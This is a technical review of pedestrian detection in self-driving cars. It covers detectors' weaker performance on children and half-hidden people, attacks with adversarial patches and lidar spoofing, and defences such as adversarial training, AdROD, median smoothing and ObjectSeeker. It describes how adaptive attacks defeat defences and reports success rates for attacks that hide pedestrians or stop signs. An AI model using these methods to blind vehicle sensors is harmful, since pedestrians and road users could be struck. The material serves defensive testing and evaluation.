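Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, compare published results for detectors from 2018 to 2022. They average the miss rate over nine threshold settings, which allow from one false box per hundred images to one per image. The best detector, F2DNet, scored 8.7% on the usual benchmark but 32.6% on people less than 65% visible. PRNet scored 10.8% and 53.3%.

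Feifel and colleagues also point out that the benchmark can ignore someone directly in front of the car if another object covers enough of them. Instead, they sort people by what hides them, such as a parked car or a crowd, and sort clearly visible people by whether they are within braking distance. They put this distance at 22 metres for a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road, counting the distance travelled during 0.4 seconds of processing and six metres of allowances. In their images, an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high at that distance, so they treat anyone at least 190 pixels high as near.

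This rule works badly for children. A child one metre tall appears 190 pixels high only within about 13 metres of the camera, so the rule would treat a visible child 20 metres away as background, even though the car already needs to brake. Lidar or a calibrated pair of cameras can avoid this problem by measuring the distance directly.

### When a person appears in an unfamiliar place

Detectors also use the pixels around a person, since the network calculates each candidate box's score from an area that can extend well beyond the box. In training images, people mostly appear on pavements and crossings, so the network learns to associate these surroundings with people. An upright blur 20 pixels high may score higher beside a zebra crossing than on a roof. This helps the network detect distant people, whose own pixels carry little information.

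The detector has only learned which patterns tend to appear together. It does not infer from a ball rolling into the road that a child may be running after it, and it cannot detect the child until part of the child is visible. The learned associations can also lower the score of a child in an unusual place, such as one sitting in the road between two cars.

*The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) tested object detection by pasting objects cut from some photographs into others. When a pasted elephant was moved around a living room, the detector missed it in some positions and mislabelled it in others. Adding the elephant could also change what the detector reported for other objects in the room, even some that the elephant didn't cover. But pasting creates unnatural edges, so the unfamiliar setting may not have caused all of these errors.

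In later work, *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) swapped the backgrounds behind objects and found that image classifiers often changed their answers. They also found that more accurate classifiers relied on backgrounds less, though they still used them. Classifiers are an imperfect guide to detectors. Many newer detectors use attention, which can draw on the whole image, but the attacks by Jayasundara and colleagues don't show how such detectors respond to an ordinary child in an unusual place.

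A tester can check whether a child's surroundings affect detection by pasting the same child onto a pavement, a crossing and an open traffic lane, at the same size and with matching light. As a control, the tester can cut the child out and paste them back into the original spot. If the detection score falls there too, the pasting causes at least part of the drop.

### The evidence on company detectors

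Carmakers and robotaxi companies may have better detectors than the ones in these studies, because they have far more driving data and many combine cameras with lidar and radar. Brandão also noted that a car sees the same person in many frames as it approaches. The large difference between YOLOv12-S and Cascade R-CNN shows how much the choice of detector matters.

Jie Zhang, who worked on the age study, argued the opposite in the King's College London release. She said that companies usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that their detectors have the same biases. This is an inference, since her team didn't test any company's detector. Company detectors probably do have some of the same difficulties, because a small child takes up fewer pixels in any camera image and reflects fewer laser pulses to any lidar. But we can't use the 20-point gap in research models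 to estimate the gap in a robotaxi.

Some of the most specific public evidence comes from internal safety documents at Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, which The Intercept reported on in November 2023. According to the documents, Cruise's cars might not take extra care around children. After simulating encounters with children, the company could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit one. In another test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but struck it with a side mirror at 28 mph.

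Cruise replied that it treated children as its highest safety priority and that its cars had beaten a human benchmark in tests of critical situations involving children. It estimated the risk of a collision with a child at one per 300 million miles and said no such collision had happened on the road. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

The documents support concern about how Cruise's cars behaved around children, but they don't give a miss rate. The collision with the dummy was a failure of the whole driving system, so it doesn't measure detection alone. Cruise's estimate doesn't either, because collisions also depend on speed, braking and where children are. Waymo's crash in Santa Monica doesn't help establish a miss rate, since the SUV hid the child until late. To answer the objection, a company would have to publish how early its cars detect visible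 children compared with adults.

### A test plan

The tester can use child-sized dummies on a closed track for dangerous situations, and recorded drives for the variety of real children. The table gives a reasonable starting set of conditions:

| What to vary | Values |
|---|---|
| Body height | 0.9 m, 1.2 m, 1.5 m, adult |
| Posture | Standing with legs together, walking side-on, running, crouching |
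| Distance when the person comes into view | 10, 20, 30 and 50 m |
| Share of the body hidden | None, a quarter, half, three quarters |
| What hides it | Low wall, side of a van, another person |
| Light | Day, street lighting, dark |

These values produce nearly 2,000 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. A sensible test plan varies one condition at a time, then covers the combinations that are most likely or most dangerous, such as a small child behind a low wall at night. Wheelchair users need a separate set of runs because they are also scarce in the training data.

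The tester needs roughly 250 independent encounters per group to measure a miss rate near 20% to within about five percentage points. A hundred frames of the same child count as one encounter, because the clothes, posture and background hardly change.

For each encounter, the main result should be the time to first detection, measured from when a set share of the person becomes visible to when the tracker first reports them to the planner. Suppose the tracker needs four detections in a row to report someone, and misses are independent. With the average miss rates Li and colleagues found, it would take about 21 frames to report a child and 8 to report an adult. At ten frames a second and 30 km/h, the car would travel 17 metres in that time for the child and 7 for the adult. Real misses tend to cluster, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a higher single-frame miss rate for children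 can leave the car less room to stop for them.

The ordinary miss rate does not always show such a delay. Suppose a child comes into view 30 metres ahead of a car at the same speed, and two detectors each miss her in 7 of the 36 frames before the car would reach her. Detector A misses her in every fifth frame, so the tracker reports her after four frames, when she is almost 27 metres away. Detector B misses her in the first seven frames and detects her in the rest, so the tracker reports her after eleven frames, when she is about 21 metres away. Both detectors have a miss rate of 19%, but only with detector A is she reported while she is still beyond the 22-metre braking distance that Feifel and colleagues calculated for a slippery road.

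The tester should therefore set a braking deadline for each speed and road surface, and report the share of encounters in which the car first detected the person after that deadline or never detected them. The tester should report this share separately for each body height and degree of occlusion.

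## Training and certifying a detector against hostile changes

An engineer whose detector fails the attack tests can try training it on attacked images, cleaning each image before detection, or changing the detector at random from frame to frame. Any of these defences can still fail against an attack that nobody has tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, but the proofs so far cover only tiny changes or a minority of objects.

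### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training means attacking the detector while it is still learning. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, with one search nested inside another:

minimise over θ: the average over all images of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every value of δ between −ε and +ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The inner problem, in square brackets, is to find the most harmful change to each image within the attacker's budget. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low despite that change. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so engineers approximate the solution with PGD. They take a batch of labelled frames, hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each frame. Then they hold the changes fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered frames. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have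 changed.

Adversarial training is slow because each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. A ten-step attack makes training roughly eleven times as long, so a detector that normally trains in two days would need about three weeks. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the direct extension to detectors as very computationally demanding, since detectors already take far more computation to train than classifiers.

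An attack can target either the class or the position of a box, so training against one kind of error can leave the detector vulnerable to the other. One solution is to calculate a separate image change for each part of the loss and train on whichever raises the total loss more. RobustDet instead adds a component that estimates whether an image is clean or attacked and sets some of the detector's weights to match. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), RobustDet scores higher than two ordinary adversarial training schemes on both clean and attacked images, though attacks still lower its score.

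Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared adversarially trained image classifiers with a standard one. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, the adversarially trained models classified 50% to 84% of clean images correctly, against about 94% for the standard model. With changes of up to 4/255, they still classified 26% to 64% correctly.

How much accuracy a model loses on unaltered images (its clean accuracy) depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studied two models that match a camera image to a known place. Plain adversarial training lowered their clean accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 points after only three passes through the data. With the paper's own method, one of them reached 47.3% accuracy under attack and lost 4.6 points of clean accuracy. Plain adversarial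 training eventually reached 56.1% under attack, but lost roughly three times as much clean accuracy.

For detectors, the most useful recent figures come from Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, who trained a small YOLO detector on images of stop signs with adversarial patches. Its mean average precision on clean images fell only from 56.2 to 53.9. The researchers then pasted patches onto other objects as well and counted the images in which the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong class or placed its box badly:

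| Object carrying the patch | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after training on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, four designs | 38–85% | 9–19% |
| Traffic light, two designs | 44–73% | 23–48% |
| Car, two designs | 87–91% | 50–61% |
| Person, two designs | 59–69% | 65–68% |

The training worked very well for stop signs, carried over partly to cars and traffic lights, and gave people almost no protection. One of the two patches for people succeeded more often after the training than before it. *LipSSD* (2026) points to a general reason, which is that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one attack goal, one budget and one loss. An engineer can add more kinds of patch to the training set, but not every pattern someone might print.

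### Removing the patch before detection

Patch removal cleans the image without changing the detector. A program looks for a region that seems out of place, for example because neighbouring pixels differ unusually sharply or because a model of normal images can't reproduce it. The program then smooths the region or paints over it, and the detector runs on the result.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, ran the broadest comparison, with 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people carrying a patch was 30.7. The table shows three of the defences, with the lowest score that each had against any patch on any detector:

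| Defence | Average score | Lowest score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 44 ms |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | About 30 s |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 71 ms |

PAD is unusable in a moving car, although its average score almost equals NutNet's. Zheng and colleagues also found that how accurately a defence locates patches is a poor guide to how well it protects the detector. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but the fewest attacks succeeded against NutNet. Testers should therefore check whether the detector finds the person, not how accurately the defence outlines the patch.

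In the physical tests, Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches from 3 to 9 metres away. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. This matters for road signs because the camera on an approaching car faces them almost straight on.

Removal also fails when a patch doesn't look like what the software is designed to detect. In Wu and colleagues' tests, SAC cut the success rate of square patches on people from 59% to 12%, but it had no effect on any of the four stop-sign designs. LGS, which smooths areas of sharp contrast, slightly raised the success rate of a smooth-textured stop-sign patch, from 38% to 41%. It also lowered the detector's clean score from 56.2 to 47.2, probably because real objects have sharp edges too.

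### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Many defences look strong because they block the attack's search. PGD uses a gradient to determine which way to change each pixel. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, so that 100, 101 and 102 all become 96. Tiny changes then have no effect, so the gradient is zero, PGD makes no progress and the detector appears robust. But changing a pixel from 100 to 105 moves its rounded value from 96 to 112, so the rounding turns a change of 5 into a change of 16. An attacker who knows about the rounding can apply it when running the detector and skip it when calculating the gradient, which makes PGD work again.

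Jayasundara and colleagues showed with their attention attacks that even a weak gradient can mislead a tester. Randomness in a detector causes a similar problem, because a change that works against one random version may not work against the next. The attacker therefore has to average the gradient over many versions.

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. The tester should attack the whole pipeline, including any cleaning step, and withhold only the random numbers that the car will draw on the road. Steps without a useful gradient need a substitute, as in the rounding example. Attacks that use no gradients are also useful, because if they do more damage than a white-box attack, something is probably blocking the white-box search. Likewise, an attacker who learns more about the defence should never do worse, since he could ignore the new information.

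Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues note in *ObjectSeeker* (2022) that adaptive attackers had broken many early patch defences for classifiers. Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that adaptive attacks could still substantially evade existing patch defences for detectors, although complex or random defences held up relatively well.

Sahu and colleagues doubt that adaptive attacks are always realistic, because these attacks may take too much computing to use against a real-time system. This concern is reasonable for pixel changes that an attacker must recalculate for every frame, but it doesn't apply to a printed patch, because its maker can spend weeks computing the pattern before using it on the road.

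### AdROD and its random detectors

Wu and colleagues propose AdROD, a defence that creates new versions of the detector while the car is driving. The attacker can't know which versions will process the next frame, so their patch has to work on versions they have never seen.

Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker puts a visible pattern on or near a real object, or projects one onto it, and can't edit the camera's images. They consider a weaker attacker, who designs the pattern for the ordinary detector, and a stronger one, who knows everything about AdROD except the random numbers it draws at run time. AdROD isn't designed to stop patterns that make a detector report objects that aren't there.

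Each version of the detector starts from a list of random numbers. A hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, turns the list into small adjustments to the ordinary detector's weights. A hypernetwork that produced all the weights from scratch would need 635 million parameters, but one that produces only the adjustments needs about 10 million. The same random numbers determine how the software shuffles the pixels within each 4 by 4 block of the image, with a different order for each colour. Training fits each version to its own shuffle. It uses only clean images and took about ten hours on one graphics card.

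Random weights and shuffling each made a stop-sign patch less effective. The patch succeeded about 70% of the time with neither, 61% with random weights alone, 50% with shuffling alone and 20% with both.

The system then has to combine the versions' results. Accepting every box from every version would produce many false objects. AdROD-I, which runs ten versions on every frame, uses the disagreement between them to filter the boxes. A patch rarely hides an object from all ten equally well, so their scores for a hidden object vary widely, while their scores for a false object tend to be similar. AdROD-I keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, and keeps weaker ones only if they are among the ten candidates in the frame whose scores vary most. It also merges in the ordinary detector's results. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, AdROD-I processes 5.4 frames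 a second, taking about 13 times as long per frame as the ordinary detector.

AdROD-II saves time by running the ordinary detector with a tracker, which adds about 3% to the running time. If a tracked object suddenly vanishes and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II runs the random versions one by one until they find the object again. Under attack, it averaged 13.9 frames a second.

For an outdoor test, Wu and colleagues printed the stop-sign pattern that Wang and colleagues had designed around braking distances. A car approached the sign from 20 metres away. The ordinary detector missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in an average of 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II.

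The defence was less effective in a third party's vehicle security challenge, which used a different camera and a car travelling at 20 km/h. Two versions of the pattern succeeded in 76% and 72% of frames against the ordinary detector. They succeeded in 31% and 22% of frames against AdROD-I, and in about 34% against AdROD-II. The wide-angle camera made the sign smaller in the image, which may explain part of the difference. These figures probably indicate how well the defence would work on an unfamiliar car better than the results from the researchers' own road do.

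AdROD's main advantage over adversarial training is that it isn't tied to one kind of object. In the earlier comparison with pasted patches, attacks on AdROD-I succeeded 9% to 17% of the time for people and 25% to 29% for cars. But for stop signs, the detector trained on stop-sign patches did slightly better than AdROD-I against all four patch designs.

Wu and colleagues also simulated a car approaching a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h. The car never missed the stop with AdROD-I, and with AdROD-II it missed rarely and only at 40 km/h. The main runs processed 20 frames a second, far more than AdROD-I managed on the Jetson. At lower frame rates, the car still never missed the stop with AdROD-I, but with AdROD-II it missed more often at 40 km/h and 5 to 10 frames a second.

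### What an attacker who knows AdROD can do

In the adaptive test, the attacker averages the loss at each step of the search over the ordinary detector and only a few of AdROD's random versions, either two or ten. The ranges in the table cover three levels of attacker knowledge, up to full access to everything but the random numbers.

| How the attacker designs the patch | Success against the ordinary detector | Success against AdROD-I |
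|---|---|---|
| For the ordinary detector only | 73% | 19.5% |
| With two random versions per step | 62–63% | 24–26% |
| With ten random versions per step | 22–33% | 15–18% |

The patch in the last row was the weakest, worse even than a patch made with no knowledge of AdROD. It should have been the strongest, because ten versions represent the real defence better than two. Wu and colleagues explain that a single patch has to hide the sign from more versions at once, which makes the search harder. That may be right, but a harder search needs more steps and restarts before anyone concludes that the defence works. The patch also lost most of its effect on the ordinary detector, even though that detector was part of the search, which suggests that the search stopped well short of the best patch.

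The 26% is therefore a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. Wu and colleagues also tried to make the random versions agree, so that AdROD-I would discard the hidden sign as undisputed, but this weakened the attack. They don't report error ranges or repeated runs with new random numbers. The stop-sign tests used about 256 images, so a rate of 20% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

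AdROD-II has a simpler weakness, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge. It reacts only when a tracked object disappears, so a patch that hides a sign from the moment the sign comes into view never triggers it. An attacker could try to arrange this by choosing a sign just past a bend. Running the random versions at regular intervals would give the car another chance to detect the sign.

### A guarantee from noisy copies

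A certificate of robustness holds regardless of how hard the tester has tried to break the detector. Chiang and colleagues obtain one with median smoothing. They add random noise to many copies of an image, run the detector on each copy and take the median of each box coordinate. There is a limit to how far an attacker can move this median by changing the image slightly.

The guarantee covers image changes with a total size of at most ε. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The standard deviation of the noise is σ, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean.

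Take the left edge of a pedestrian's box, and suppose that a share p of the noisy copies puts it at position q or further left. An attacker who changes the image by ε shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ε ÷ σ standard deviations. The share can't fall below the value it would have if the shift pushed the cloud straight across a flat boundary:

new share ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε ÷ σ)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With noise of 0.25 and a total change of 0.1, ε ÷ σ is 0.4. Let q be the 65.5th percentile of the noisy positions. Since Φ⁻¹(0.655) is 0.4, the detector still places the edge at q or further left in at least Φ(0), or 50%, of the noisy copies of the attacked image, so the median can't move to the right of q. By the same argument, it can't move to the left of the 34.5th percentile. If these percentiles are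 at pixels 610 and 616, no attack with a total change of 0.1 or less can move the median edge outside that range.

The proof holds for every attack of that size, but the size is tiny. Spread evenly over the 2,764,800 values of a 1280 by 720 colour image, a total change of 0.1 comes to 0.1 ÷ √2,764,800, or about 0.015 of one grey level per value. Chiang and colleagues certified changes of up to 0.36, or 0.055 of a grey level per value, which widens the range to the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Altering every value by one grey level gives a total change of 6.5, about 18 times their limit. An attacker may concentrate the change in one place, but even on a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, 0.36 allows less than three grey levels per value, which is fainter than any printed pattern.

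Detectors also return different numbers of boxes for different noisy copies, so the software has to match the boxes before it can take a median. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position and group them by class and by region of the image. They also remove most of the noise before detection, because otherwise average precision on clean images falls below 10. Even with these steps, YOLOv3's average precision on clean images fell from 48.7 to 31.9. Its certified average precision, the score guaranteed under any attack within the limit, was only 4.2.

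They used 2,000 noisy copies per image. A detector that takes 15 milliseconds per image would need 30 seconds for one frame.

Chiang and colleagues suspect that the smoothed detector is much more robust than the certificate shows, because a 20-step attack lowered its recall by only 1.1%. The attack was a weak test, though, since it estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, while the detector takes a median over 2,000. The true robustness could lie anywhere between the certified result and the attack result.

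### A guarantee from masked images

Xiang and colleagues' ObjectSeeker defends against printed patches by hiding parts of the image. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the frame. For each line, it blanks out one side and then the other, producing 120 masked images. If the image contains one patch, some masks will usually cover it completely and leave much of the pedestrian visible. The attacker cannot influence those masked images, so an ordinary detector can find her in them.

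The detector also runs on the full image, and the software discards any box from a masked image if more than 60% of its area lies inside a full-image box of the same class. An attacker could create a false box in the full image to get a good masked box discarded, but a false box large enough to do that must itself overlap the pedestrian. The system therefore still reports something where she is, which makes the proof possible.

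To certify an object in a labelled test image, the software looks, for each allowed patch position, for a mask that covers the patch and still lets the detector draw a good enough box. If it finds one for every position, no patch of that size in those positions can hide the object from the detector, whatever is printed on it. The table shows the share of objects that Xiang and colleagues certified with the detector YOLOR on two collections of everyday photographs, for a square patch covering 1% of the image.

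| Patch position | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to it | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| Anywhere, including on the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

The last row applies to a patterned shirt or a sticker on a sign. The figures are low partly because the patch is large. In a 1280 by 720 image, 1% is a square of 96 by 96 pixels, which would hide almost all of a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and no detector can find someone completely covered.

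The certificate guarantees the class but barely constrains the box, because any overlap with the object counts. It doesn't cover false objects or faint changes to the whole image. It also assumes a single patch. In a test on 200 images, the certified share of VOC objects fell to 5.1% with two patches of half the size that could be on the object. The calculation requires the object's true location, so an engineer can certify test images but not the frames a car records on the road.

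ObjectSeeker reduces accuracy only slightly. YOLOR's clean average precision fell from 94.3 to 92.9 on VOC and from 70.3 to 69.3 on COCO. But ObjectSeeker needs much more computation, because it runs the detector 121 times on each frame. Wu and colleagues found that their YOLO detector took 96.6 times as long as usual with it. On the Jetson, that would be about 1.4 seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 20 metres. Xiang and colleagues cut the time to 40 milliseconds on VOC images, but only with eight graphics processors and other shortcuts.

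Wu and colleagues also confirmed the weakness against patches on the object. In their attacks, one patch on a car succeeded 91% of the time with or without ObjectSeeker.

Later work has mostly improved certificates for classifiers. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the right label, from certified detection, which guarantees a warning whenever a patch changes the label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tests such certificates on traffic signs, with patches covering 2% of the image. A guaranteed warning could be useful in a car, which can slow down in response. But these models receive images already cropped to the sign, so they don't have to find it in a street. *LipSSD* (2026) described certified defences for object detection as still at an early stage.

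### Comparing the defences

The clean scores below are average precision on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Chiang and colleagues measured the median smoothing score with YOLOv3, and Wu and colleagues measured the others with a small YOLO detector. Times are relative to the ordinary detector.

| Defence | Threat covered | Time per frame | Clean score, before and after | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
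| Adversarial training on stop-sign patches | Patches like those in training | No change | 56.2 → 53.9 | Strong for matching patches, poor for people |
| Patch removal with SAC | Patches that look like those it expects | 5.6 times | 56.2 → 55.8 | Good on some patches, no effect on others |
| AdROD-I | Patterns that hide real objects | 13 times | 56.2 → 54.1 | One team's tests, with a limited adaptive attack |
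| AdROD-II | Patterns that hide objects already tracked | 1.03 times, about 5 under attack | Not measured | As for AdROD-I |
| Median smoothing | Any total change up to 0.36 | 2,000 times | 48.7 → 31.9 | Proof, with a certified score of 4.2 |
| ObjectSeeker | One patch that hides an object | 97 times | 56.2 → 55.7 | Proof for 15.5% of COCO objects if the patch can be on them |

For a car that has to process at least ten frames a second on modest hardware, adversarial training and AdROD-II are the realistic choices. An engineer could combine them by using an adversarially trained model as AdROD's ordinary detector, but would have to test the combination from scratch, because the shuffling and the new weights might reduce the robustness gained in training. The clean scores are averages over 80 kinds of object, from people to toothbrushes, so a loss of two points could mean a slight decline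 for every kind or a large one for small pedestrians. The engineer should therefore repeat the tests with children and half-hidden people before accepting any of these defences.

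## Checking the camera against other sensors, earlier frames and maps

Even a hardened detector will miss some pedestrians, so many cars check the camera against another kind of sensor, frames from the last few seconds or a stored map. Such a check only helps if it doesn't fail at the same moment and for the same reason as the detector.

### What each sensor measures

A camera can tell a red light from a green one, but it works poorly in the dark, and the software has to estimate distance from the image. Lidar measures distance directly by timing a laser pulse:

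distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its own light pulses. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from an object 30 metres away. Lidar works at night because it supplies its own light, but fog and snow scatter the pulses. Radar works much better in fog and rain, and it measures how fast an object is moving towards or away from the car. Its resolution is coarse, so a pedestrian next to a parked car can blend into the parked car.

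Some failures affect several sensors at once. Small children and snow are difficult for both cameras and lidar, and none of the three sensors can be relied on to detect a child behind a van. Poor calibration can spoil the comparison even when every sensor works. If the lidar's recorded direction is off by one degree, the lidar data places a pedestrian 40 metres away about 70 cm to one side of where the camera shows her.

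### How one sensor can mislead the others

Engineers can combine the sensors' data at three stages. In raw-data fusion, the software projects the lidar points onto the camera image, and one network processes both. In feature fusion, separate networks turn each sensor's data into learned features, usually on an overhead grid, and another network merges the grids. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares the finished boxes.

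When a system fuses raw data or features, the network learns in training how much weight to give each sensor. If the lidar was nearly always right in the training data, the network may give little weight to a pedestrian who appears only in the camera image. An attacker who removes the pedestrian's lidar points can then hide her from the whole system. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks through to the car's behaviour, states that removing an object from the lidar data leads to a collision if lidar dominates the fusion. Attacks can also work through the camera alone. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in a later review also titled *SoK*, list a 2024 attack that disrupted fusion models this way.

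Late fusion is easier to inspect. The software projects the lidar box into the image and, if it overlaps enough with the camera's box, treats the two as one object. Engineers have to decide whether the system keeps a box that has no match. Discarding it can remove a real object that one sensor missed, but keeping it can make the car brake for an object that one sensor falsely detected.

### Why two sensors are less than twice as safe

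Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person 1% × 1% of the time, or 0.01%. Now suppose that a share s of each sensor's misses has a common cause that defeats both. With p as the miss rate of each sensor:

joint miss rate ≈ s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Pedestrians missed by both |
|---|---|
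| None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |

If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a common cause, both sensors would miss about 1,080 pedestrians in a million encounters, about 11 times the 100 they would miss if their errors were independent. A third sensor with the same miss rate and the same common cause would lower the joint miss rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because almost all the remaining misses come from the shared cause.

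Shared causes of failure are likely because the sensors sit on the same car, face the same street and often feed networks trained on the same labelled drives. If those drives contain few crouching children, both detectors may be bad at finding them. An attacker can also deliberately create a shared cause of failure.

A tester can measure the overlap by counting how many of the pedestrians the camera missed were also missed by the lidar. In the 10% case above, the lidar would miss about 11% of them, compared with 1% of pedestrians in general. The labels must come from a source other than the car's sensors, such as dummies placed at known positions, because annotators who work only from the car's recordings may never label someone whom both sensors failed to record.

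### What 48 studies of attacks cover

Khan and colleagues started with 124 papers on attacks against the perception systems of self-driving cars and kept 48, published from 2019 to 2025. They classified each paper's attacks by the sensor targeted, the stage at which the attack interferes, its goal, the attacker's knowledge, the means of attack, the test environment and whether the paper proposes fusion as a defence. They also sorted the attacks into 20 methods, from stickers on signs to false radar signals.

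Only seven of the 48 papers describe attacks on sensor fusion, and several of those attacks interfere with just one sensor. Khan and colleagues found no real-world test conditions for three of the seven. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the physical attacks, which used specially made objects to interfere with camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Reflective material such as metal foil can distort the radar and lidar signals, while the object's appearance misleads the camera.

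The review identifies three gaps. Few researchers have attacked several sensors in a coordinated way, none of the reviewed papers covers attacks that degrade a sensor gradually, and only 15 include real-world tests. Coordinated attacks are rare partly because they need expensive equipment and several kinds of expertise. Khan and colleagues also blame a widespread assumption that fusion is secure because it is redundant. Researchers who successfully attack one sensor often recommend adding others without testing whether that would stop the attack.

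To illustrate the danger, they simulated an attack by pasting a picture of a pedestrian into recorded camera images and adding a matching cluster of lidar points at the same place. The model detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 for a real car in the scene. But they show only one representative scene and report no tests with only the picture or only the points. The model was a version of PointPillars, which the review describes elsewhere as a lidar detector, so the points alone may have caused the false detection. The simulation also assumed that an attacker could produce both signals on a real road, aligned to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds.

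### Lidar spoofing at 60 km/h

The evidence for attacks on lidar alone is stronger. Lidar spoofing means shining a laser at the sensor so that it records false distances. In a high-frequency removal attack, the spoofer fires pulses much more often than the lidar does. The lidar registers them as its own echoes, and the points that outlined a pedestrian scatter at random. According to *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026), researchers generally consider hiding an object more dangerous than creating a false one because it is more likely to cause a fatal crash.

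For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that keeps a lidar spoofer pointed at a moving sensor from up to 110 metres away. An infrared camera finds the lidar by its laser light, and a motor aims the spoofer. The device solves much of the problem behind the usual doubts about the threat, which is that spoofing needs precise aim, tight timing and continuous contact with a moving sensor (*Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, 2026).

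They tested the device on a private road, with a pedestrian standing two metres beside the lane. One lidar, the Livox Horizon, had no pulse fingerprinting. The other, the AT128, did: it checks the pattern of returning pulses to recognise its own. Against the AT128, the researchers used an adapted attack that fires faster but only while the lidar is scanning the target. Here are the results at 60 km/h, from four drives per lidar:

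| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, detected without attack | Horizon, attack success | AT128, detected without attack | AT128, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The Horizon results are alarming because the car needs 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. The AT128 results are harder to interpret at short range because, even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only about half the time between 20 and 30 metres. A 50% attack success rate at that range is therefore little evidence that the attack had any effect.

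Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle driven by the Autoware platform. It normally stopped seven metres from an inflatable mock car, but under attack it hit the mock car at 5 km/h. In another test, they created a false wall, and the vehicle stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The obstacle detection used lidar, so the test doesn't show whether a camera would have prevented the crash. The equipment was expensive, the road was straight and flat, and the researchers say that robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures.

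Better lidars can make spoofing harder. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip that gives each shot a random fingerprint, meant to let it accept only its own echoes. More elaborate fingerprints need more laser pulses, but the total power has to stay safe for people's eyes. Fingerprints also offer no obvious protection against mirrors, which redirect the lidar's own pulses. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues used mirrors to add and remove objects in real lidar data, and showed that this disrupted Autoware's object detection.

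Testers who can't build a spoofer can use *ATLAS* (2026), which adds simulated attacks to recorded Waymo drives. Because it covers sequences of frames, they can also test whether tracking helps against the attacks.

Adding more sensors of the same kind gives weaker protection than adding a different kind. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a full-size Audi with a printed pattern and photographed it with several cameras. The pattern misled detection models that combine several camera views. It removed an average of 51% of the detections that the same car received in normal paint, on models whose internals the attack had not used. All the detection models belonged to one family, BEVFormer, and a badly placed box counted as a miss.

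### Earlier frames and maps

Objects don't normally vanish, jump sideways or change from a van into a bicycle, so a system can look for errors by comparing each frame with earlier ones. AdROD-II, for example, checks for tracked objects that disappear. Using earlier frames can fill a short gap in detection, but it can also preserve a mistake. If the system first tracks a pedestrian as a parked vehicle, the earlier label may delay the correction. Similarly, a car that stores detected signs could keep a false stop sign after it is no longer detected in the camera image.

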